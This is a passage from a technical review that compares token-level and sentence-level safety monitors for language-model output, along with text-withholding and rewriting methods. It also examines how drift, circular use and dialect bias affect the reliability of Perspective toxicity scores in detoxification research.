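### Do token monitors raise more false alarms?

SentGuard's own results do not show that they do. The table gives the false-positive rates of SentGuard and two 8B guards from Qwen. Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained on token labels and Qwen3Guard-Gen on complete texts. SentGuard's rate on StreamSafe is calculated from its average over the five tests.

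| Test | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Qwen3Guard-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 7.9% | 10.8% | 14.0% |
| Safe-RLHF | 15.2% | 15.3% | 20.2% |
| XSTest | 4.6% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.5% | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| StreamSafe | 4.8% | 12.6% | 45.4% |

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-trained monitor, raises fewer false alarms than SentGuard on XSTest and WildGuardTest. The gap on XSTest is tiny. The percentages are consistent with SentGuard flagging 17 of 368 safe answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagging 14. SentGuard has a large advantage only on StreamSafe, which comes from the same source as SentGuard's training data. On the other four tests, the false alarm rate averages 8.1 percent for SentGuard and 8.5 percent for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

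The experiment may not compare the two units, because each guard runs at the end of every chunk and the researchers describe no separate test in which Qwen3Guard-Stream decides at every token. If they ran no such test, the table compares two models at the same unit.

On WildGuardTest, SentGuard flagged 88.7 percent of unsafe answers within two chunks, compared with 52.8 percent for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Most of this lead seems to come from training SentGuard on labels for partial answers, rather than from the unit it judges. When the researchers trained it only on complete answers but still tested it chunk by chunk, it flagged 61.3 percent. They give no false-alarm rates for this version, so the labels for partial answers may also have made the guard quicker to flag harmless text.

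### Forecasting from every token

*Predict, Don't React* (April 2026) still makes a decision at every token but changes what the monitor predicts. Its monitor, StreamGuard, estimates a forecast score, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream's output is closer to a prefix score.

The researchers get the training targets from rollouts. Four language models each complete a prefix four times, and Qwen3Guard rates the 16 completed answers. The average rating is the target:

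v = (1/16) Σ_m O(completed answer m)

where O is the rating, from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). If the guard rates 12 completions 1 and four completions 0, the target is 0.75. A neutral opening such as "The" gets a low target even in an answer that turns out to be harmful, provided that most other continuations are harmless. At the last token, the target is simply the label of the actual answer.

The table compares the 8B StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode. The last column shows StreamGuard when its target is the highest of the 16 ratings instead of their average.

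| Measure | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard | StreamGuard, highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on six sets of answers | 80.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| Unsafe answers flagged on time | 89.9% | 92.6% | 95.1% |
| Flagged late | 2.2% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Missed | 7.9% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| False alarms on XSTest answers | 4.6% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

The timing results come from the 813 unsafe answers that Qwen used to test its own monitor. A flag is on time if it comes at any point before the end of the sentence that annotators marked as the first unsafe one. In 91 percent of the answers, this is the opening sentence. Because all the answers are unsafe, a monitor that flagged every answer immediately would always be on time. The last column shows how a monitor can get better timing simply by raising more false alarms.

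The ordinary 8B StreamGuard improves the timing without this drawback, at least on XSTest, whose harmless answers contain words that often appear in unsafe ones. The evidence is weaker at the next size down, where StreamGuard 3B flagged more answers on time than Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B (92.4 versus 91.0 percent) but also had more false alarms (6.0 versus 4.9 percent).

The two monitors are also built on different language models and trained on different data, so the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from forecasting. Training the same model on both kinds of label would show this.

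Judging every token evidently does not have to produce more false alarms than judging every sentence, even though it means hundreds of decisions per answer instead of a few dozen. The StreamGuard paper tested both monitors token by token, requiring two flags in a row, and each flagged about 4.5 percent of harmless XSTest answers. SentGuard, which judges sentences, flagged 4.6 percent of what appears to be the same set.

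Checking every token need not take much more computing time than checking less often. The token monitors in *Predict, Don't React* took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, so a 160-token answer would take between 0.4 and 1.5 seconds. SentGuard's 16 checks of an answer this long take about 0.6 seconds, though the hardware may differ. SentGuard makes fewer decisions but writes out each verdict as text, whereas StreamGuard adds only a small classifier to a model that reads each token once.

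Developers can space training labels further apart than decisions. StreamGuard's average F1 on answers remained 81.9 when the researchers calculated forecast targets for only about one token in eight.

### Do token labels teach a monitor to react to single words?

*NExT-Guard* (March 2026) also supports judging every token but rejects training on token labels. It argues that such labels make a monitor react to isolated keywords rather than to the whole context. Its method takes a guard trained only on complete texts and looks for signs of harm in the guard's hidden states.

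Their method runs a sparse autoencoder on the hidden state at each token. To find the relevant features, the researchers take a collection of safe and unsafe texts and record the highest activation of each feature anywhere in each text. They then give feature j the weight

s_j = (mean on unsafe texts − mean on safe texts) / (standard deviation on unsafe texts + standard deviation on safe texts)

and keep the features with the highest weights, usually 32. The risk score of a token is the sum of its feature activations, each multiplied by the feature's weight. The system stops the answer when this score passes a threshold.

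Suppose a feature averages 6 on unsafe texts and 1 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 3 and 2. Its weight is (6 − 1) / (3 + 2) = 1. Another feature averages 2 on unsafe texts and 1 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 2 for both, so its weight is 0.25. If their activations on "clown" are 4 and 8, together they contribute 4 × 1 + 8 × 0.25 = 6 to the word's risk score.

The researchers describe the method as needing no training, because it can use public autoencoders. However, they mention training an autoencoder on the guard model in their experiments, and the method always needs labels for complete texts.

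The table gives F1 scores on answers. All three systems have 8 billion parameters, and NExT-Guard uses the hidden states of Qwen3Guard-Gen.

| Test | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Qwen3Guard-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 88.8 | 61.7 | 63.2 |
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 85.1 |
| Average | 84.3 | 75.7 | 77.7 |

NExT-Guard's lead comes entirely from Safe-RLHF. On the other two tests, it averages 82.1, slightly below Qwen3Guard-Stream's 82.7. The Safe-RLHF result is also hard to interpret. No other guard in the comparison scores above 64 on that test, yet *SentGuard* reports scores between 86 and 93 for similar guards on a test set of the same name. The two papers may have used different versions of the test.

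NExT-Guard also leads on prompts, with an average F1 of 90.8 against 84.0 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, but most of that lead may come from the choice of mode. The 84.0 is close to Qwen3Guard-Stream's published results in loose mode. Its strict-mode results, which *Predict, Don't React* lists, average 90.3 on the same three tests.

The evidence that token labels cause overfitting consists of selected examples and a timing test. The researchers chose 300 answers because the harm in them was easy to locate, and annotators marked the first explicitly unsafe token in each. NExT-Guard tended to fire near the marked token. Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM, which both learned from token labels, often fired earlier.

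A monitor that fires early may have reacted to a keyword, or it may have correctly detected where the answer is heading. SCM might also fire early because its training labels mark harmless nouns and verbs in harmful sentences. To show overfitting, the researchers would have to test the monitors on harmless answers that contain alarming words, but they report no false-alarm rate for such answers. In both of the other papers, Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged less than 5 percent of such answers in XSTest.

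NExT-Guard is also at risk of overreacting to single words, because it selects features by their highest activation on any one token and stops an answer when a single token exceeds the threshold. The hidden state reflects the preceding context, so NExT-Guard is not necessarily a keyword detector, but the same is true of the monitors it criticises.

### What do measures of timing reward?

These papers each measure timing differently, and the choice of measure can change which monitor looks better. Suppose a ten-sentence answer begins with harmless background and turns harmful in sentence six. Monitor A flags sentence one, and monitor B flags the first harmful word in sentence six. Only A succeeds if the measure is detection within the first two sentences, but both succeed on the on-time measure. B does better when flags are compared with the human mark, as in *NExT-Guard*.

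None of these measures shows whether A correctly predicted that the answer would become harmful or flags every answer on the subject. A better test would include harmless answers with the same opening sentences. If A also stopped those, the subject alone would explain its early flag on the harmful answer.

Another weakness of the mean first detection sentence is that it leaves out harmful answers that the guard misses. A guard that flags two harmful answers, one at sentence 1 and the other at sentence 9, has a mean of 5. A guard that flags only the first answer, also at sentence 1, has a mean of 1 and looks faster, although it missed the second.

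The percentage of an answer read before flagging can also mislead, because it depends on the answer's length. SentGuard read 27 percent of an unsafe answer before flagging it on BeaverTails but only 5 percent on WildGuardTest. Judging by the number of tokens it saved, it read a little over 20 tokens in both cases, but the WildGuardTest answers are about five times as long.

### What can withholding text guarantee?

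A buffer lets a system check text before anyone sees it. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, works out exactly what this guarantees for a fixed list of two-pattern rules. A text breaks a rule once both of its patterns have appeared anywhere in the text. The system checks each chunk before releasing it and withholds the chunk that would break a rule.

If a rule matches text containing both "neighbour" and "clown", an answer might arrive in three chunks: "Your neighbour", "sounds like a" and "clown". Withholding the third chunk keeps the completed pattern from appearing, but the user has already read "Your neighbour sounds like a".

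Frost's program stores which partial matches are still open and updates them with each character, so it does not need to reread the answer for every chunk. It also separates permanent matches from provisional ones. At the end of a chunk, "clown" counts as a complete word, but the next chunk might turn it into "clownfish". Frost proves that this method makes the same decision at the end of each chunk as a full reread would, however the text is divided. In about 200,000 test cases, the program never differed from a full reread. Frost ran these tests himself, and his company sells the system that uses the program, so an independent check would be useful.

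The proof covers the rules as written, including their mistakes. For example, the system blocks the chunk "My neighbour breeds clown" when "fish" arrives in the next chunk, but passes the sentence when "clownfish" arrives in one piece. The system also misses paraphrases and any harm not on the list, and Frost makes no claim about how much harmful text it catches.

A learned guard provides a still weaker guarantee. SentGuard's buffer ensures that the guard has approved each chunk before the user sees it, but the guard can be wrong. A later sentence can also change the meaning of an earlier one. "Your neighbour is one of a kind" sounds like a compliment until the next sentence, "Thank goodness there is only one", turns it into an insult. By then, the user has already seen the first sentence. To keep the whole insult from the user, a system must hold back the complete answer until the guard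 has checked it, and the guard must recognise the insult.

### Redoing text instead of stopping

Withheld text can also be rewritten, and some methods do this for a whole continuation at a time. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) tests an early example, UDDIA, on GPT-2 Large. At every token, UDDIA uses a toxicity classifier to adjust a few of the model's parameters, on the first attempt in the upper 18 of its 36 layers. After finishing a 20-token continuation, it measures the text's perplexity. If this is too high, it rewrites the whole continuation while adjusting three fewer layers. It repeats this until the text is fluent enough or no layers are left, in which case it keeps the most fluent attempt.

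With a perplexity limit of 30, UDDIA reduced toxicity probability from 52.0 to 18.9 percent and perplexity from 25.5 to 22.6. Yang and colleagues then tested the method without the redo step. Adjusting 18 layers every time removed much of the toxicity but made the text far less fluent, while adjusting only a few layers kept the text more fluent but removed less toxicity. Redoing the continuation gave a better balance than any fixed number of layers, but generation took up to twice as long.

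This is evidence for adding a check of the whole text to token-level correction rather than replacing token-level correction with it. The redo step responds to poor fluency, not toxicity, and each new attempt still corrects every token. Yang and colleagues also found that intervening only at selected tokens was less effective than intervening at all of them.

### Which unit suits which task?

Steered decoding has to score tokens, though the best score for this purpose still describes the finished text, as the example of "full" showed.

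A whole-answer check suits text that nobody reads as it is generated, such as emails and comments awaiting publication. It has the most context and leaves every remedy available. It is also slightly more accurate. On the six sets of answers in *Predict, Don't React*, the 8B Qwen3Guard-Gen averages 83.6, compared with 81.9 for StreamGuard. For a short list of forbidden strings, a pattern matcher that withholds the chunk that would complete a match is more predictable than any learned guard.

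For live chat, the evidence does not favour either tokens or sentences. Training on partial answers matters more than the unit, and a developer can combine decisions at every token with a one-sentence buffer. If a guard flagged a sentence partway through, the system could hold it back until it was complete and have a second guard judge it, instead of ending the answer. A false alarm on "Our new manager is full of" would then only delay the user briefly while the chatbot wrote "ideas".

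## How far can toxicity scores be trusted?

Many of the results for rewriting, steering and retraining depend on scores from Perspective. Of the 241 papers in the review by Hartmann and colleagues, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and another 29 used it to filter training data. Comparing two methods by their scores makes sense only if the scorer gives the same text the same score each time, and is useful only if people would broadly agree with the scores. Perspective, which is about to close, has problems with both consistency and agreement with people.

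### The same text, scored twice

In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore the texts of RealToxicityPrompts (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The texts had not changed since 2020, but the number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49 percent decrease, though its counts give 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The original dataset had 25,000 full sentences in each of four toxicity bands. After rescoring, the highest band had 5,228 and the lowest had 48,600.

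Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The prompts whose scores rose most contain obvious swearwords, often inside longer words. The newer version is therefore probably better, but its scores still can't be compared with the old ones.

Researchers often score new continuations with the current version of Perspective API but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than they do when both are rescored, especially on toxic prompts. The likely reason is that about half of the prompts labelled toxic in 2020 no longer count as toxic, and these milder prompts draw milder continuations.

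Rankings change too. HELM, the benchmark introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), adds models over time without rescoring the earlier ones. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of its 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd because its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 0.101. If a change of 0.017 can move a model 12 places, the ranking is weak evidence of differences between the models in the middle of it, whichever version of Perspective produces the scores.

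The rescoring also covered UDDIA, the method that redoes a continuation when its perplexity is too high. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236 only months after publication, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Perspective that would explain the drop. The UDDIA paper took its baseline scores from the 2021 DExperts experiment, so its reported reduction in toxicity probability, from 52.0 to 18.9 percent, compares scores from different years. Some of that reduction may be due to changes in Perspective rather than to UDDIA.

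### Why does PPLM seem to make GPT-2 more toxic?

The same problem affects a 2026 table by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, which lists an expected maximum toxicity for GPT-2 Large of 0.385 without any intervention and 0.520 with PPLM, the gradient-based steering method. Taken at face value, these scores mean that PPLM makes the model much more toxic.

The PPLM figure is five years older than the table. It appears in the 2021 paper *DExperts*, along with the figures for GeDi, DExperts and further training on non-toxic text (DAPT). Weng and colleagues, whose 2025 table contains the same rows, state in an appendix that they copied these four figures from the 2021 paper. They apparently measured the untreated GPT-2 themselves, since they do not list it among the copied results and a second experiment of theirs gives it nearly the same score, 0.386.

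In the 2021 experiment, untreated GPT-2 Large had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.527. Both experiments used 10,000 non-toxic prompts, 25 continuations of each and the same sampling method. The perplexity of the output, which doesn't depend on Perspective, was almost the same (25.5 and 25.6). The model probably wrote similar text both times, and Perspective probably scored it more leniently the second time.

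The table below compares each copied result with both baselines.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Change from the 2021 baseline (0.527) | Change from the later baseline (0.385) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 0.520 | −1% | +35% |
| DAPT | 0.428 | −19% | +11% |
| GeDi | 0.363 | −31% | −6% |
| DExperts | 0.314 | −40% | −18% |

Compared with the 2021 baseline, which is the right one for these rows, no method made GPT-2 more toxic. PPLM still had almost no effect, though, and the change in Perspective cannot explain that. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues had found a large effect for PPLM, using a smaller GPT-2 and fewer samples. The 2021 team had to retrain PPLM's classifier for the larger model, and they ran the method on only 1,000 prompts because it was slow.

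Mixing scores from different dates also makes the newest method, LTLA, look better by comparison. LTLA scores 0.152, which is 61 percent below the later baseline. If DExperts kept its 40 percent reduction under the later scoring, it would score about 0.23 instead of 0.314, and LTLA's lead would be about half as large. This estimate assumes that all scores shrink in proportion, which is only roughly true. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts from the 2021 experiment, most methods kept their relative positions, but DAPT looked better than before.

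Even the comparison between LTLA and its predecessor TRACE (0.152 against 0.163) is uncertain. The rows for TRACE and untreated GPT-2 are identical to those that Weng and colleagues published in 2025, so Yidou-Weng and colleagues seem to have reused them. A small update to Perspective between the two evaluations could easily account for the gap of 0.011.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their generated texts with the date of scoring, and that anyone comparing a new method with an old one rescore the old texts. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed control set of texts each time a model is added. If the control scores change, the benchmark's maintainers must rescore everything. This check takes little work, and it would have exposed the problem in both HELM and the LTLA table.

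### What does a score of 0.7 mean?

A stable scorer could still be measuring the wrong thing. Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70 percent chance that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalises the scores to a dataset in which half of the texts are toxic, and few real collections have that proportion.

Suppose that, in such a half-toxic dataset, 70 percent of the texts that score about 0.7 really are toxic. In a collection where only 2 percent of texts are toxic, the odds for a text with the same score are

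(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.02 / 0.98) = 0.048

which is a probability of about 4.5 percent. The calculation assumes that toxic texts resemble each other in both collections, and so do harmless ones, but it shows how much the meaning of a score depends on where the text comes from. Nor does the score measure severity. A text at 0.9 need not be ruder than one at 0.6, although expected maximum toxicity averages the numbers as if they were amounts of rudeness.

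Detoxification makes toxic text rarer, so a high score should be weaker evidence of toxicity after detoxification than before. Human ratings in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* fit this. People rated continuations using instructions adapted from Perspective's. For continuations from detoxified models that Perspective scored above 0.75, the human and automatic scores differed substantially. Welbl and colleagues discuss this in terms of false positives and doubt that lowering the automatic scores further would make the text less toxic to human readers.

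Selection alone could produce this result. For example, 100 high-scoring continuations might include 80 toxic ones and 20 false alarms. If a method removes 90% of the toxic ones but only half of the false alarms, 8 toxic continuations and 10 false alarms remain. More than half of the remaining alarms are wrong, even though the scorer is no worse. The lowest scores in the literature are the most vulnerable to this effect. LTLA's toxicity probability is 0.015 and TRACE's is 0.016, and without human ratings nobody can tell how much of either figure is real toxicity.

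Human comparisons can also make a method look less impressive than its scores do. In *DExperts*, raters compared pairs of continuations of 120 prompts and judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percent more often than the reverse. Toxicity probability, measured with Perspective, was 0.128 for DExperts and 0.520 for GPT-2. The two results are compatible because toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, a chance of about 3 percent would produce GPT-2's 0.520, and most pairs would contain nothing toxic.

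### What the scorer cannot see

Perspective scores a short text without its context. "You absolute clown" gets the same score whether a friend or a stranger writes it, and a reply that quotes an insult in order to condemn it can score as badly as the insult. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* acknowledges that its evaluation lacks this context and doesn't make clear who decides what is toxic. It still uses Perspective rather than newer classifiers because other researchers had already studied Perspective's limitations thoroughly. That is a fair reason, provided that people who use the results also know those limitations.

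The definition is also somewhat inconsistent. Jigsaw's public version requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues report that the instructions let annotators apply the label if either condition held. They also question whether toxicity drives people away, citing a 2025 field experiment in which users spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

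Toxicity scores are less accurate when researchers use them to measure something other than rudeness. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study that compared Perspective with human judgments of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Even at the best threshold, F1 was only 0.33. This shows that Perspective scores are a poor measure of incivility, which is related to toxicity but distinct from it. It does not show that Perspective is bad at detecting insults.

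Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues note is missing from the published documentation. Standard 20-token continuations are far shorter than this, but the 1,000-token continuations in LTLA's long-text test run to roughly 4,000 characters in English. If Yidou-Weng and colleagues sent each text in one piece, Perspective scored about the first eighth of it. This might explain why untreated GPT-2 has a slightly lower expected maximum toxicity on the long texts (0.369) than on the short ones (0.385), even though a longer text has more room for an insult.

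### Training and testing with the same scorer

Hartmann and colleagues consider circularity one of the most serious problems. Researchers have used Perspective to filter training data, to label examples for new classifiers, and then to grade the resulting models and classifiers. Grading with Perspective cannot reveal the mistakes it made in filtering or labeling, because it repeats them.

In TRACE, for example, Weng and colleagues fitted the token weights to Perspective's scores for GPT-2's text, then used Perspective to measure the result. Suppose Perspective wrongly gave high toxicity scores to texts containing the word "gay". TRACE would learn a low weight for the word and steer the model away from it. Perspective would then score the output as less toxic, so avoiding the word would count as an improvement. LTLA also uses Perspective for both fitting and evaluation.

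Hartmann and colleagues name DExperts as another example, which is only partly right. Its two guides learned from human-labelled comments from a Jigsaw competition. The method that depended on Perspective in that experiment was DAPT, which was trained on the 2 percent of documents with the lowest Perspective scores.

The remedy is to add a second, independent scorer. Weng and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate Gemma's output, with higher ratings for less toxic text. The untreated model scored 4.39, DPO 4.65 and TRACE 4.69. These ratings support the claim that both methods reduce toxicity, and they put the three in the same order as Perspective does. The gap between TRACE and DPO is too small to establish which is better.

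The review is a position paper and does not measure how often circular grading changed a result. It also notes that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so closed competitors may be no better.

### Whose language do the errors affect?

Errors in toxicity scores fall unevenly across kinds of text, so they can bias results as well as add noise. Jigsaw found early on that its own tool, Perspective, rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. It published the finding and ran a public competition on the problem. Hartmann and colleagues list later studies in which Perspective flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs too often and missed hate speech against marginalised groups. In a 2021 study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

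A detoxification method that learns from such scores, or from similarly biased human labels, can pass the bias on to the model. Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested this in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). Their first test used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted existing tweets before and after detoxification. They measured this separately for toxic and non-toxic tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, for non-toxic tweets in African American English, and for non-toxic tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

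Perplexity rose sharply on the toxic tweets, as it should, but it also rose on harmless ones. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention a minority identity. A factor of 4.3 means the model gives each token, on average, less than a quarter of its former probability. The gap widened as Xu and colleagues applied stronger detoxification. At the strongest setting, perplexity on African American English was about 400 times that on White-Aligned English. That ratio includes any gap that existed before detoxification, but the model at that setting can hardly predict the dialect.

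The usual benchmark would not detect any of this. A model that avoids the word "Muslim" altogether can still produce fluent text with low toxicity, but it works less well for people who want to talk about Muslims or who write in a dialect it no longer handles.

These numbers are five years old and are not an estimate of how current chatbots behave. The more recent studies in the review mostly test scorers instead of detoxified models. One from 2025 found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so at least one cause of the problem persists. It is still unclear whether newer steering methods pass this bias on. TRACE and LTLA are obvious ones to test because they give each token the same weight in every context, and their main results are averages that could hide a large effect on one group. Repeating the 2021 perplexity test would require only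 the steered model's probabilities for a few sets of tweets.

### What happens when Perspective closes?

Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until December 31, 2026. In its notice, it attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities, lower demand for a standalone tool, and its own move to new challenges. It offers no direct help with migration, but mentions other tools that Perspective inspired. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the model and the annotation guidelines, but Jigsaw does not say in the notice whether it will release the model. Without the model, nobody will be able to reproduce published Perspective scores or score new text the same way after the service closes.

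Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues sent Perspective the texts of 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, PolygloToxicityPrompts and Civil Comments, and saved the scores it returned for about 5.9 million texts. The archive contains identifiers, query dates and six scores per text, but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. Perspective does not disclose its version number, so the dates are the only record of which version produced a score.

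Researchers can calibrate a replacement by running a new classifier on the archived texts and finding which of its scores corresponds to 0.5 on Perspective. Old and new results would still not be interchangeable, because two classifiers can flag the same share of texts but disagree about which ones. Anyone testing a new method will have to rerun the older methods and score everything with the same classifier.

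Researchers can keep a fixed copy of Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, so its scores don't drift. Several of the experiments with sparse autoencoders and contrastive decoding already use it. But it was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it shares much of Perspective's concept of toxicity and most of its validity problems. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in its documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. It also covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

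OpenAI's moderation service is free, like Perspective, and would create the same dependence. It sorts text into 13 fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. Open guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of harmful text into a prompt. This is more flexible, but teams that use different prompts measure different things. Both models also detect unsafe content rather than rudeness. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier offers both reproducible results and a clearly stated scope.

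General language models can also act as judges. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, compared Perspective with GPT-3, prompted to classify text as toxic or not, on a new set of difficult examples. They found troubling weaknesses in Perspective across several categories of toxicity. But language models also miss some kinds of toxicity, such as the microaggressions in the tests by de Wynter and colleagues. A judge's ratings can also depend on its prompt, and a company can update or withdraw a commercial model, as Jigsaw has done with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want researchers to disclose the settings and prompts of any judge they use. For new evaluations, they prefer human labels where possible and calibrated open classifiers otherwise.

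The continuations from the 2021 DExperts experiment are public, and rescoring them with the current version of Perspective would show how three older steering methods, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, compare with newer ones. The continuations are not among the 77 archived datasets, so someone would have to rescore them before the end of December.
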